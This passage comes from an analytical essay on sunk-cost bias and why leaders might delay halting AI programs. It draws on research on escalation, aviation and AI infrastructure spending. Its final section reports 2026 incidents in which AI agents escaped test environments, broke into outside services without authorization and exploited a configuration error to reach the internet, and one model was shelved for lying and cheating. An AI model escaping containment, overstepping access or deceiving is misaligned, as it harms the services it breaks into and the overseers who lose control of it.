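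The people who ordered the shutdown also had not paid for the plants. The utilities had, and they resisted. RWE, which owned two of the seven reactors, challenged the order in court and won because the authorities had not given it a proper hearing. In 2021 the government agreed to pay the utilities about €2.4 billion in compensation for the wider phase-out. If RWE alone had decided, its two reactors would probably have kept running.

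Merkel had extended the reactors' lives only months earlier, so self-justification should have made her slow to act. But Fukushima gave her a public reason to change her mind without admitting that she had judged badly before. She argued that an accident in a country as technically advanced as Japan had changed her view of the risk, which is a legitimate use of new information even though nothing had happened to the German reactors. Changing course was also popular. Many Germans had opposed nuclear power for decades, and an earlier government had already passed a law to phase it out. Merkel's party also faced an election in the state of Baden-Württemberg on March 27, and it lost power there despite her change of course.

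It also helped that the first step was small. A three-month suspension committed nobody to closing the reactors for good, other power stations could cover the shortfall, and restarting would have been fairly cheap if the safety review had gone well. By the time the government made the closures permanent, the eight reactors had been off for months without blackouts. Having them off had become the status quo, which politicians are reluctant to disturb.

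## Why a crisis may lead to mild measures instead of a halt

Merkel's government acted within days of Fukushima, while the companies in Guenzel's study took years to sell what they had bought. In an emergency, there is little time to decide, the warning signs are often ambiguous, and a mistake can kill people. In most experiments on escalation, participants instead read a clear account of the bad news, take as long as they like to answer, and risk at most a small bonus.

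### How organizations respond to threats

In *Threat Rigidity Effects in Organizational Behavior*, Staw, Sandelands and Dutton (1981) proposed the *threat-rigidity thesis*, under which a threat affects individuals, groups and organizations in similar ways. They take in less information, and control passes to fewer people, usually higher up. Both changes push them toward whatever response they have learned best.

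The thesis predicts that an organization under threat will do what it is used to doing, whether that means stopping or carrying on. A crew that has often rehearsed an emergency shutdown may well shut down promptly. A company that has always fixed faults while its system kept running will probably try to do so again. According to Staw and colleagues, a response that worked before may be the right one when conditions change gradually, but it can make the threat worse when they change radically.

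The response also depends on where people think the threat comes from. A group that blames something outside itself and expects to win rallies around its leaders and ignores dissent, while a group that blames its own failings or expects to lose becomes less united and its members start to dissent. The same AI incident could therefore have opposite effects in two companies if one saw it as a fault in its own system and the other as an attack by outsiders.

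Staw and colleagues based their argument on existing research, and much of their evidence on individuals came from the 1940s and 1950s. In a later experiment, researchers gave 27 three-person teams a complex planning task and told some of them that the oxygen level might drop while they worked, although it never did. The threatened teams processed less information and held fewer discussions, and their leaders were more controlling. *Why a threat state during a task conflict may be detrimental* reports three other studies, in which group members who felt threatened by a disagreement held more rigidly to their first opinions than those who felt challenged by it.

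*Organizational Actions in Response to Threats and Opportunities* found that threats had the effects on companies that the threat-rigidity thesis predicts. Asija and Ringov, in *How the Threat of Knowledge Loss Drives Firms' R&D Dynamism*, report that the threat of losing knowledge can make a firm's research less adaptable under some conditions. DeBode, Mazzei and colleagues (2025), in *Old Habits Die Hard*, complain that researchers have often strayed from the theory's core arguments and still need to clarify which threats cause rigidity. The thesis is a reasonable guide to how a frightened team will work together, but we can't use it to predict whether a particular company will stop.

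Threat-rigidity theory predicts that people under threat fall back on familiar behavior, while prospect theory predicts that people facing a loss become more willing to gamble. The two theories can still predict the same choice in an escalation situation, because carrying on with a failing program is both familiar and a gamble. George et al. (2006) combine them to predict how organizations respond to threats to their legitimacy.

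Research on business change suggests that a threatened organization may redirect its spending without changing how it works. According to ESCP's *Overcoming organizational inertia when a paradigm change is necessary*, Gilbert (2005) found that managers who saw a change as a threat became willing to move resources, but their organizations' routines became more rigid. An AI company that reacted like this might spend heavily on safety while training and releasing models much as before.

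### Pilots who fly on into bad weather

Pilots of small aircraft face time pressure, ambiguous warnings and mortal danger together. Under *visual flight rules*, they fly by looking out of the window and must stay clear of cloud and poor visibility. Wiegmann and Goh (2000) report in *Visual Flight Rules (VFR) Flight into Adverse Weather* that accidents in which these pilots flew into bad weather made up 2.5 percent of American general aviation accidents from 1990 to 1997, but about 11 percent of the deaths.

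Safety specialists use the term *plan continuation bias* for sticking to a plan after conditions have changed. In one example from SKYbrary's *Plan Continuation Bias*, an airline crew flew a Boeing 767 into severe hail near Milan in July 2023 because they decided too late to fly around it.

Wiegmann and Goh had 32 pilots from a university training program fly a simulated trip of about an hour. After 45 minutes, visibility fell to two miles, below the legal minimum. The pilots had five minutes to turn away, but 22 flew on. On average, the pilots who flew on overestimated the visibility by 1.4 miles, while those who turned away estimated it correctly. Those who flew on also rated their own skill more highly than those who turned away.

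These two differences, together with how often the pilots said they took risks, correctly classified 87 percent of them, though guessing that everyone would fly on would already have been right 69 percent of the time. The pilots also gave their visibility estimates after the flight, so some who continued may have been defending a decision they had already made.

Wiegmann, Goh and O'Hare (2002), in *The Role of Situation Assessment and Flight Experience in Pilots' Decisions*, found that pilots who met bad weather early in a flight flew farther into it before turning away than those who met it late, and were more optimistic about the conditions. This suggests that time already spent was not the main reason for flying on, since pilots would then have persisted more late in a flight. A later simulator experiment with 36 licensed pilots found that those who had already flown farther were more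 likely to continue, but only in one of its two scenarios.

Accident records are consistent with the sunk-cost explanation, but, as with the nearly finished building, they can't separate the effect of time spent from the effect of being close to completion. Australia's transport safety bureau, the ATSB, found that the chance of flying into bad weather was highest in the last fifth of the planned distance. By then a pilot has flown a long way, but is also close to the destination, and the forecast from before takeoff is getting old.

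The studies of pilots suggest that people often continue because they don't recognize the danger. This limits how far the investment experiments apply to emergencies, because their participants know that the project is in trouble. Past spending could still matter if it made people interpret the warning signs more optimistically, which is easy to do when the signs are ambiguous.

An obvious danger should weaken the sunk-cost effect. Someone who drives through a blizzard to avoid wasting a $12 ticket would probably not drive through a forest fire. When Wiegmann and Goh asked pilots what had mattered to their decision, those who continued and those who turned away both rated not killing anyone highest, at an average of almost 7 out of 7. But pilots share the danger with their passengers, and they can see the cloud. The head of an AI company may know of the danger only from test results that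 experts dispute, and most of the people at risk may be strangers.

### Acting without stopping

A leader who is reluctant to halt a program can't easily do nothing once a warning is public. A mild measure lets the leader respond without admitting that the program was a mistake or giving up hope that the money spent will pay off. In Thaler's terms, the mental account stays open. A mild measure can still be the right choice, as the example of running a faulty plant at lower pressure showed.

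Bad news also makes people want to act. Feldman and Wong (2018), in *When Action-Inaction Framing Leads to Higher Escalation of Commitment*, describe an earlier study about two soccer coaches who each lose a match, one after changing the team and the other after leaving it alone. In that study, 78 percent of people thought the coach who made changes would feel more regret, but only 31 percent thought so when told that both teams had also lost their previous match.

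Feldman and Wong tested whether this wish to act affects escalation. They used a version of Arkes and Blumer's plane story in which the company had spent only half of its $10 million budget. For some participants, the company had to approve more money, so the project would end unless they acted. For others, the company had already set aside the whole budget, so the project would continue unless they acted. The table shows their average willingness to continue, on a scale from 0 to 100.

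| Experiment | Continuing takes action | Stopping takes action |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Students in Hong Kong | 57.2 | 39.8 |
| 2. Americans online | 53.5 | 45.0 |
| 3. Americans online | 49.5 | 38.9 |
| 4. Students in Hong Kong, first answer | 54.0 | 46.5 |
| 4. The same students, after imagining how they would feel | 54.3 | 44.0 |

People were more willing to continue when continuing was the active choice. This is the opposite of the status quo bias that Sheffer and colleagues found among politicians. The pooled effect was 0.37 standard deviations using the students' second answers from the fourth experiment, and would be about 0.33 using their first answers. Taken alone, the differences in the second experiment and in the first answers of the fourth could be due to chance. All four experiments also used the same scenario.

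The finding might be encouraging for anyone who wants AI companies to stop in time, because a training run normally continues until somebody ends it, which makes a halt the active choice. But a leader may also be able to act without stopping the program, by restricting access or adding monitoring. If people mainly want to do something, a mild measure could satisfy them and reduce support for a halt. This is a guess, because Feldman and Wong's experiments did not include a middle option.

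Mild measures may also appeal because they are middle options. Consumer researchers have found that a product gains buyers when it becomes the middle choice, such as a camera priced between a basic model and an expensive one. They call this the *compromise effect*. Every mild measure is a middle choice between "continue unchanged" and "full halt", although people may not choose in an emergency the way they do when shopping.

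The number of options on the list may also matter. Feldman and Wong cite a 2014 article by Kwong and Wong on how dividing up the options can reduce or exaggerate escalation. Suppose the members of a board have no firm views and spread their support evenly over the listed options. If the only options are continuing and halting, halting gets half of the support. If the list also includes three mild measures, halting gets only a fifth. An adviser who wanted a halt could reverse this by listing a one-month halt, a six-month halt and a permanent one.

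### How the last mistake affects the next decision

People who handle an emergency have often handled others and may have got the last one wrong. *How decision failures shape escalation of commitment* (Nickel, Schuhmacher and Kuester, 2026) compared managers who had wrongly stopped a project with managers who had wrongly continued one.

In their first experiment, 126 managers from a European survey panel imagined that their company had spent €15.68 million on an airbag sensor. Launching it would cost another €3 million, and the forecasts for profit, sales and market share were all below target. Before deciding, the managers read about their previous project, a brake sensor. Some read that they had backed it and it had failed. Others read that they had advised against it and a competitor had then succeeded with a similar product. The second group was 1.2 points more willing than the first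 to continue with the airbag sensor, on an 11-point scale (p = .036).

In the second experiment, 176 American managers made the earlier mistake themselves. They could launch a self-repairing concrete with an expected value of $1.16 million or sell the technology for $1.10 million. Whichever they chose, they then learned that it was the wrong choice. Next they had to choose between continuing with an adhesive, whose expected value had fallen to $1.17 million, and selling it for $1.8 million. Selling was clearly better, but 64 percent recommended continuing. Managers who had wrongly sold the concrete technology were 0.7 points more willing to continue with the adhesive than those who had wrongly launched the concrete (p = .041).

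That second difference depends on adjusting for the managers' appetite for risk and knowledge of the industry. The adjustment makes sense, because people who like risk may be more likely both to launch the concrete and to keep the adhesive. Without it, the correlation is only 0.06, which could easily be chance. Neither experiment included managers with no earlier mistake, so we can't tell whether wrongly stopping makes people persist later, wrongly persisting makes them stop later, or both.

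Nickel and colleagues expected regret to explain the pattern. Managers who thought they might regret continuing were less willing to continue, and those who thought they might regret stopping were more willing. But the type of earlier mistake did not clearly change either kind of regret on average, only among managers with certain personalities. For example, after a wrongful stop, those most focused on achieving gains were more afraid of giving up too soon. These results need replication in a larger sample.

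If the main effect is real, a false alarm makes the next halt harder. Nickel and colleagues cite work by Dye, Eggers and Shapira on hurricane evacuations to support the idea that a mistake in one direction leads people toward the opposite mistake. A correct halt will often look like a false alarm. If a system has a 5 percent chance of causing a catastrophe, halting it may be the right decision, but 95 times in 100 there would have been no catastrophe without the halt. If a competitor keeps a similar system running without trouble, the leader who halted will look like the manager who turned down the brake sensor.

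### A model of the delay

A simple model shows how reluctance to write off past spending could delay a halt without delaying a mild measure. The amounts are invented and in billions of dollars. An AI program is worth 100 if nothing goes wrong, and a catastrophe would do 10,000 of harm. A mild measure costs 20 and halves the risk. A full halt earns nothing and removes the risk. If *p* is the probability of a catastrophe when the program continues unchanged, the expected results are:

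- Continue: 100 − 10,000*p*
- Mild measure: 80 − 5,000*p*
- Full halt: 0

Taking the mild measure instead of continuing gives up 20 and avoids 5,000*p* of expected harm, so it is worthwhile when *p* is above 20 ÷ 5,000, or 0.4 percent. Halting instead of taking the mild measure gives up the remaining 80 and avoids the other 5,000*p*, so it is worthwhile when *p* is above 80 ÷ 5,000, or 1.6 percent. The mild measure is therefore the best option when *p* is between 0.4 and 1.6 percent.

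Now suppose that the leader sees a halt as an extra loss of 200 because it would mean admitting that past spending was lost. This extra loss is a *write-off penalty*. The leader now values a halt at −200 and won't order one until *p* is above 280 ÷ 5,000, or 5.6 percent. The leader still adopts the mild measure when *p* reaches 0.4 percent, because neither continuing nor the mild measure requires writing anything off.

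| Probability of catastrophe | Continue | Mild measure | Full halt | Halt as the leader sees it | Best option | Leader's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 80 | 70 | 0 | −200 | Continue | Continue |
| 1% | 0 | 30 | 0 | −200 | Mild measure | Mild measure |
| 3% | −200 | −70 | 0 | −200 | Full halt | Mild measure |
| 6% | −500 | −220 | 0 | −200 | Full halt | Full halt |

This leader responds to the first warnings exactly as an unbiased leader would. Outsiders might take that as a sign of good judgment and be surprised when the mild measure stays in place at 3 percent.

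The length of the delay depends on how fast the risk grows. An increase from 1.6 to 5.6 percent is a factor of 3.5, which under exponential growth takes log₂(3.5), or about 1.8, doublings. If the risk doubled every six months, the halt would come about 11 months late.

The general formula follows from the two limits. Let *V* be the value that the mild measure keeps (80), *W* the write-off penalty (200), and *H* the harm that still counts under the mild measure (5,000, which is half of 10,000). A halt is best from *V* ÷ *H*, and the leader orders one at (*V* + *W*) ÷ *H*. Dividing the second by the first removes *H*:

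> Delay = doubling time × log₂(1 + *W* ÷ *V*)

A worse catastrophe therefore makes the leader halt at a lower risk but doesn't change the length of the delay. If the harm were ten times as large, the right time to halt would be when the risk reached 0.16 percent, and the leader would halt at 0.56 percent, which is again 1.8 doublings later.

### What happens when the assumptions change

The penalty of 200 is the least certain number in the model, because no study has measured how leaders would feel about writing off an AI program. A penalty of 20 would delay the halt by about 0.3 doublings, and a penalty of 2,000 by about 4.7. The delay is a mistake only if the penalty reflects a bias. If restarting the program after a halt would really mean a loss of 200, and the leader took that into account, the halt would still come at 5.6 percent, and waiting until then would be right.

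Another doubtful assumption is that the leader knows *p*. Uncertainty alone does not change the limits in a single decision, because only the average estimate of *p* matters. Suppose experts think there is an 80 percent chance that *p* is 0.5 percent and a 20 percent chance that it is 10 percent. The average is 2.4 percent, which is high enough to justify a halt, but a leader who used the most likely figure, 0.5 percent, would choose the mild measure.

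A leader might also underestimate the risk consistently, as the pilots who flew on did with the weather. A leader who thinks the risk is a third of its true size will take each measure only when the risk is three times the level that justifies it. For a leader who counts only a fifth of the harm, because the rest falls on other people, the risk must be five times that level.

The last assumption is that mild measures carry no penalty, but restricting access to a product loses customers and may look like an admission of failure. If the leader sees the mild measure as an extra loss of 50, that makes it a less attractive alternative to halting, so the leader adopts it later and halts somewhat sooner. If the extra loss were more than 130, the leader would skip the mild measure and go straight from continuing to halting at 3 percent.

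| What distorts the decision | Mild measure starts at | Full halt starts at | Delay of the halt, in doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.4% | 1.6% | 0 |
| Penalty of 200 on a halt | 0.4% | 5.6% | 1.8 |
| Penalty of 200 on a halt and 50 on the mild measure | 1.4% | 4.6% | 1.5 |
| Leader thinks the risk is a third of its true size | 1.2% | 4.8% | 1.6 |
| Leader counts a fifth of the harm | 2.0% | 8.0% | 2.3 |

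Misjudging the risk or ignoring harm to others can delay a halt about as long as the write-off penalty does, but both also delay mild measures. The penalty therefore better explains why an organization would take mild measures promptly and then never go further. A real cost of stopping could also explain this pattern, so the pattern would not prove bias.

The penalty can make even a nearly useless measure attractive. Suppose the mild measure still costs 20 but removes only a tenth of the risk. It is then never the best option, because the right course is to continue until the risk reaches 1 percent and then halt. A leader with a penalty of 200 would instead continue up to 2 percent, then adopt the measure, and halt only at 3.1 percent. The delay formula doesn't apply to this case, because it assumes that the mild measure would be the best option just before the halt even without the penalty.

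Risk may also rise suddenly. If an accident raised the estimate from 1 to 10 percent overnight, the leader would order a halt at once despite the penalty, because 10 percent is above both limits. A leader is therefore more likely to stop in time after a sudden, obvious event like Fukushima than during a slow rise in risk.

The model also treats the decision as a single choice, but leaders can reconsider every year. Suppose that the figures are yearly and the leader realizes that the growing risk will eventually force a halt. Waiting then only postpones the penalty. At an interest rate of 5 percent, postponing a loss of 200 for a year is worth 10, which moves the limit from 1.6 to just 1.8 percent, so the leader would hardly delay. The leader would delay for as long as 1.8 doublings only if they believed that the halt might never be necessary, or expected to have left by the time it came,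 so that a successor would have to write off the money.

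## What a halt to AI would write off, and for whom

A leader's write-off penalty would probably depend on how much past spending a halt would turn into a loss. That amount is much smaller than the headline figures for AI investment, which combine money companies have spent with money they have promised and money analysts think they may spend.

### What companies have spent and promised

The four largest spenders in the United States are Amazon, Alphabet (which owns Google), Microsoft and Meta. Their capital expenditure, which is spending on long-lived assets such as buildings and servers, came to about $410 billion in 2025, and they planned about $725 billion for 2026, according to a Financial Times count reported by Tom's Hardware in 2026. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) puts their combined plans for 2026 at $720–740 billion as of late October, slightly less than in July, because Microsoft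 expected some capacity to arrive late. They had spent over $515 billion of that by the end of September. Fitzgerald thinks they will probably spend about $1 trillion in 2027.

These totals are an imperfect measure of AI investment. According to Goldman Sachs' *Global AI Investment Is Forecast to Exceed $1 Trillion in 2026* (2026), they include some money unrelated to AI and leave out private companies and firms in other countries.

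Companies have also committed to large payments that they haven't yet made. *Purchase Commitments, Explained* (Sean, 2026) describes a *purchase commitment* as a contract to buy servers, power or buildings later, which stays off the balance sheet until the seller delivers. Companies also sign leases on data centers that have yet to open, and *Leases Not Yet Commenced* (Sean, 2026) puts these at about $1.3 trillion for the four companies and Oracle. Al Bayan's *شركات كبرى تتعهد بـ 3 تريليونات دولار للذكاء الاصطناعي* reports another $1.9 trillion in purchase commitments for the same five. Some of the payments stretch over 30 years, and some are for content licenses or consumer gadgets.

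Alphabet has promised the most. *Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3* (Rijo, 2026) cites $924.4 billion of purchase commitments and $130.5 billion of leases that have not started, both from Alphabet's latest quarterly report. Alphabet has also given $98.5 billion of guarantees for other companies' data centers and power equipment, which it pays only if those companies' tenants or projects fail.

OpenAI gets much of its computing power from other firms. Stan (2026), in *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn*, reports that OpenAI gave investors a computing spending target of about $600 billion in February 2026, and that a presentation from July put the figure at $856 billion. Bernstein analysts, who counted only the contracts OpenAI has disclosed, estimated $614 billion by 2030 if every contract goes to plan, according to ITHome's *伯恩斯坦：OpenAI 至 2030 年算力基础设施支出或达 6140 亿美元*. The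 bills fall due as data centers open, so delays and cancellations would reduce or postpone them.

### What is sunk and what is not

The table sorts the main items for a company that halts its AI systems for good.

| Item | Sunk | Recoverable or avoidable |
|---|---|---|
| Chips and servers | The value they have already lost | Resale, rental or other computing work |
| Buildings | Fittings that only AI needs | Other computing, or another use of the land |
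| Power connections | Little, if somebody else wants the power | Transfer to another user |
| Trained models | The whole cost of training | Later use, if the halt ends |
| Equipment on order | Cancellation fees and minimum payments | The rest of the price |
| Leases not yet started | Rent due whatever happens | Subletting, or a negotiated exit |

Chips and servers take the largest share of the money. In *Tracking Trillions*, Lee and Greenbaum (2026) give the assumptions behind an investment model they built at Goldman Sachs. At their prices, a new Nvidia chip with its share of a server costs $80,500, while space for it in a data center would cost roughly $50,000 and its power supply about $8,000.

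The chips also lose value fastest. Lee and Greenbaum put their useful life at four to six years, compared with about 20 for a building and 25 or more for power equipment. A $50,000 chip with a five-year life loses $10,000 a year on the company's books, and it may lose its real value sooner if a much better chip comes out. But rents for older Nvidia chips are still high enough to suggest useful lives of five to six years or more. Lee and Greenbaum can't tell whether those rents reflect lasting usefulness or the current shortage of computing power.

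If one company stopped, its competitors would probably want its chips, but if every company stopped at once, the chip shortage would end and the main buyers would disappear. The chips' salvage value also depends on which systems stop. A halt that covered only the most capable models would let owners run older models on the same chips.

Buildings are harder to generalize about. Lee and Greenbaum write that an AI data center costs $15–20 million per megawatt, compared with roughly $10 million for an older type, and much of the extra money pays for cooling and dense wiring that another user might not need. Some data centers designed less than two years ago may already be inadequate for the newest chips, so they would lose part of their value even without a halt.

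A trained model is a file of numbers, and storing it costs almost nothing compared with training it. The training cost is sunk whether or not the company runs the model. A stored model loses commercial value as competitors release better ones, but it would lose value much more slowly if they had stopped too.

### Contracts that are hard to leave

Many contracts for computing power are *take-or-pay*, meaning that the customer must buy a minimum amount or pay for it anyway. Suppose a company expects $10 billion of revenue, after its other costs, from capacity that it can lease for $9 billion. Before it signs, giving up the plan would cost it $1 billion. Once it signs a take-or-pay lease, giving up the plan would cost it $10 billion, because it owes the rent either way. The sunk-cost effect plays no part in this increase, which happens before the company has spent any money.

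For the country as a whole, stopping before the building goes up still saves the labor and materials, even though the tenant owes the rent. In principle, the tenant could pay the landlord to cancel, and both would be better off than if the landlord built something useless. Morgan Stanley's analysts doubt that this would be easy. Zhao (赵) reports in *AI资本局* that suppliers use take-or-pay contracts to raise loans, so a customer who wants to renegotiate may have to deal with the supplier's lenders as well.

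Dagens PS's *AI-jättarnas dolda skuld växer* reports that the four companies and Oracle together held $209 billion more cash than debt in June 2021, and that they now have an adjusted net debt of $106 billion, $88 billion of it Oracle's. A company owes its debt whether or not it halts, so repayments, like past spending, don't affect the comparison between halting and continuing, unless the halt bankrupts the company. In that case, its lenders would bear part of the loss.

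### A halt of weeks and a permanent halt

A hypothetical data center shows how much the length of a halt matters. Its owner paid $10 billion for chips and $6 billion for the building and power connection. The data center earns $5 billion a year more than it costs to run, and these future earnings are worth $18 billion today.

| Amounts in $ billion | Six-week halt | Permanent halt by this owner | Permanent halt by everyone |
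|---|---|---|---|
| Future earnings given up | 0.6 | 18 | 18 |
| Money from selling the chips | 0 | 5 | 1 |
| Money from selling the building and power connection | 0 | 5 | 3 |
| **Cost of halting from now on** | **0.6** | **8** | **14** |
| Purchase cost not recovered by selling | 0 | 6 | 12 |

The forward-looking rule uses the line in bold and ignores the last one. A leader who faces a write-off penalty would count both. The chips get older during a six-week halt, but adding that loss of value to the $0.6 billion would count the same loss twice, because a chip's value comes from the money it will earn.

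A short halt doesn't require anyone to declare the chips, the building or the model a loss, so the sunk-cost effect should be weak when the proposal is to stop for a few weeks. Such a halt does have other costs, such as customers who switch to a competitor and don't come back. A leader who resists it probably has another reason, such as competition or a fear that the halt will become permanent.

### Lost revenue is not a sunk cost

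Most of what AI companies would lose in a halt lies in the future. OpenAI expects its revenue to triple to $105 billion in 2027, according to a report by The Information cited in CNA's *OpenAI expects cash burn to surge to $45 billion in 2026* (2026). A halt through 2027 would put most of that revenue at risk. An executive who opposed a halt for this reason, or out of worry that a competitor would use the time to catch up, would be applying the forward-looking rule.

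A fall in the share price is also a forward-looking loss, but it largely overlaps with the loss of revenue. Share prices reflect what investors expect a company to earn, so an executive who lists both losses counts much of the damage twice.

Investors don't always reward companies for continuing to spend on AI, either. The four largest spenders lost almost $900 billion of market value after publishing their results for the third quarter of 2026, according to a Financial Times report cited in Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*. Amazon, Alphabet and Meta together spent $45.2 billion more in the quarter than their businesses brought in. Alphabet lost about half a trillion dollars of market value, partly because growth in its search business had slowed. Shareholders who dislike the spending might welcome a slower build-out, but a full halt would also take away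 the revenue they hope for.

This does not make it right to resist a halt. Strangers would bear most of the harm from a catastrophe, as in the case of the faulty plant. A company may also count revenue it would lose to a competitor if it stopped alone, but that loss would fall on its shareholders and hardly on the public. Teaching its executives about sunk costs would not change these incentives.

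### Who would be deciding

Founders and chief executives are the most likely to show the sunk-cost effect, because they chose the strategy, persuaded others to pay for it and would have to announce that it had failed. In the mergers Guenzel studied, the effect of past cost was roughly half as strong once the responsible chief executive had left. Founders and chief executives also have the most to gain from continuing, which makes their motives hard to separate. Amazon's management defended its spending in October with an argument about the future, which may be sincere. It called AI a "once in a lifetime opportunity" and said that its cloud business could reach $1 trillion in yearly revenue within five to ten years.

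Directors also have a reason to justify the spending, because they approved it. But they usually didn't propose it and can blame the chief executive, so their bias toward continuing is probably weaker. They can also replace a leader who won't stop, except where a founder holds most of the votes, as Mark Zuckerberg does at Meta.

Lenders should be less attached to AI than either group. A lender can at best get its loan back with interest, as The Business Times' *The huge lurking leverage of AI hyperscalers* points out, so a spectacular success is worth little more to it than a modest one. Lenders have been scrutinizing obligations such as Meta's leases on unopened data centers, and the price of data-center debt has fallen. Still, a halt would cut off the revenue that repays their loans, which would give them a sound forward-looking reason to oppose it. Some might also lend more to a struggling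 borrower to rescue an earlier loan, which can be either sensible or an escalation of commitment.

Debt matters more for smaller companies. Bernstein's analysts think specialist firms that rent out computing power and rely on expensive borrowing would come under the most pressure if the shortage eased. If such a firm came close to bankruptcy, its owners might gamble for resurrection. Alphabet and Microsoft are nowhere near bankruptcy.

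Governments mostly didn't make the investment in AI, so self-justification should affect them least. But they have tied tax revenue, economic growth and national prestige to it, which gives them reasons to continue that don't depend on what anybody has spent. Data centers provide about 39 percent of the budget of Loudoun County, Virginia, which has more than 200 of them. In June 2026, South Korea's government named AI data centers one of its three main investment priorities, according to The News International's *Data centre backlash hits $42bn of Europe projects*.

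Politicians could still show some bias. The experiments on the interpersonal effect found that other people's losses can sway a decision, and the politicians whom Sheffer and colleagues interviewed were more willing than citizens to extend a disappointing program. The bias should be stronger in a leader who has subsidized AI companies or built a reputation on their success. This ranking is an inference from mergers and experiments, and a particular founder could easily be more willing to stop than a particular minister. Governments do have an advantage, because unlike everyone else on the list, they are supposed to count the harm to the whole public.

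### Whether a pause gets harder each year

Some people argue that the AI build-out will make a pause impossible. *Anthropic Proposed a Global AI Pause*, a blog post by marcom that promotes the technology firm PalTech, claims that $7.6 trillion of "committed" infrastructure makes a pause harder each year. On this view, every new data center adds people who would lose from a slowdown.

The $7.6 trillion matches the total in Lee and Greenbaum's model, which they call a scenario and expressly not a forecast, so it does not measure committed money. They started from estimates of Nvidia's future data-center sales, assumed that Nvidia would receive 75 percent of all spending on computing (so $300 billion of Nvidia sales would imply $400 billion in total), and added the buildings and power that the chips would need. The total covers 2026 to 2031, with $765 billion in the first year, so nine-tenths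 of the money falls in 2027 or later, and a halt would avoid much of it. The $3.2 trillion of leases and purchase commitments is a better measure of what large companies have signed, though it also includes things unrelated to AI.

The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of large technology companies, makes a better-sourced argument about lock-in. It contends that companies and governments are building infrastructure that the public will go on paying for, and that this creates a *path dependency*, in which early choices make later alternatives more expensive. It adds that seven technology companies made up more than 30 percent of the value of the S&P 500 share index, in large part because of AI. A collapse in AI would therefore hurt the whole stock market, and the companies could become too big for a government to let them fail. The institute is writing about market power and subsidies,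 but its argument extends easily to a safety pause, since a government that feels unable to let AI companies fail would also hesitate to shut down their main product.

Part of this argument is sound even for people who ignore sunk costs. Finished construction makes continuing cheaper, as it does for a half-built power plant, and signed take-or-pay leases reduce how much money stopping would save. In the threshold model, both raise the level of risk at which a halt becomes the right choice. But more computing power may also produce more dangerous systems, which would lower that level again.

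The short life of chips limits the argument. Suppose a company buys $100 billion of chips at the end of every year and writes off each purchase evenly over five years. After the fifth purchase, its chips are worth $300 billion on its books, and the figure is the same after the tenth and the twentieth. The amount a halt would write off keeps growing only if spending keeps growing, as it has very fast until now.

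### Projects that opponents have stopped

Critics of the lock-in argument can point to the many data centers that local opponents have already stopped. *Data Center Cancellations Surpass $260 Billion in 2026* (Random Lengths News, 2026) reports that the research firm Heatmap Pro counted at least $260 billion of canceled projects in the first nine months of the year, about half of it in the third quarter. Roughly half of the projects that met local opposition in 2026 were canceled. *Inside the Box* (Jefferson Public Radio, 2026) reports that more than 300 cities, towns and counties have banned or suspended data-center construction, and that New York's governor paused state permits for the largest data centers in July.

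The exact scale is uncertain. *Data center cancellations double* (McLaren, 2026) gives $64 billion for the third quarter, half of Heatmap Pro's figure. Data Center Watch's *Q1 2026* counts about $130 billion for the first quarter, but includes projects that were only delayed. Many developers never disclose what a project would cost.

Whatever the right total is, most of it was planned spending. Projects are most likely to fail early, before the developer has bought the chips or poured much concrete, so canceling them avoids future costs and writes off little. The developer can also build somewhere else. The four largest companies spent 84 percent more in the third quarter, when cancellations peaked, than a year earlier. Opposition also doesn't always stop a project. Fortune's *Communities are blocking billions in data centers* (2026) reports that residents of Saline, Michigan, voted against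 a $16 billion data center and construction began weeks later.

One case did involve a large sum already spent. In 2026 Amazon paid $427 million, about four times the assessed value, for a former university campus in Loudoun County, where it planned four data-center buildings. In October, after residents protested, it agreed never to build them. Freedom Bunker's *Data Center Alley Goes Dark* (2026), which draws on the Washington Post, reports that Amazon will use most of the land for housing and other development, give 25 acres to the county and pay $5 million into a housing fund.

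Amazon gave up the plan soon after paying for the site, which counts against the idea that technology companies can't abandon an investment. But stopping was easy here. The land has another use, the alternative was an expensive court case, and the whole purchase price was about 0.2 percent of what Amazon plans to spend in 2026. The county gave up tax revenue from buildings that didn't exist yet. The data centers already running there stayed open, so neither side had to switch off a system that customers were using.

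## How AI companies and governments responded to the incidents of 2026

AI companies also kept their customers' systems running in 2026, when their own agents, AI models that carry out multi-step tasks by themselves, got out of control. In July, OpenAI's agents escaped from a closed test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and four other services, as Fortune (2026) reported. Anthropic's models entered outside systems without authorization during security tests, and in September an OpenAI research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. By late October, OpenAI had told more than 100 organizations about unauthorized activity by its agents, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

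### What stopped and what kept running

Most of the pauses that followed affected *reinforcement learning* (RL), a stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and earns rewards for success. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), RL is among the riskiest work because it can combine a very capable model with tools and network access.

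Right after the July incident, OpenAI stopped using its most advanced models for research where they could execute code or use tools that reach the internet. It soon restored a more limited form of this work and reviewed the rest case by case. On August 18 it announced a two-week pause in RL training of its latest models intended for release, and said its largest planned RL run was still on hold. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the company restarted the large run on August 28 but was still holding back some smaller experimental runs.

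On August 31, Anthropic disclosed in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had suspended cybersecurity evaluations of unreleased models and paused higher-risk RL environments, the sets of tasks and tools that models train on. Nolan (2026) notes that this made Anthropic the second of the leading labs to reveal a temporary training pause. Two weeks earlier, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), Anthropic had said that its most capable models would not need a pause if it followed the safeguards in its 186-page report. The two statements are compatible, since Anthropic paused some environments and not whole models, but the earlier one would not have led readers to expect any pause.

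OpenAI's September pause was wider. NDTV's *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents* reports that the company halted both training and evaluation of its most capable models. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* adds that RL training and internal use of the models resumed on October 1, 11 days after the pause began. On September 29, *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) reported that OpenAI had launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna the week before, which was during the pause.

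The day before Gangwar's article, OpenAI said it had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, the planned successor to its flagship model GPT-6 Astra. It said this was separate from the training pause, according to Digital Trends' *OpenAI cancels its next AI model because it couldn’t be trusted*.

| Response in 2026 | What stopped | How long | What kept running |
|---|---|---|---|
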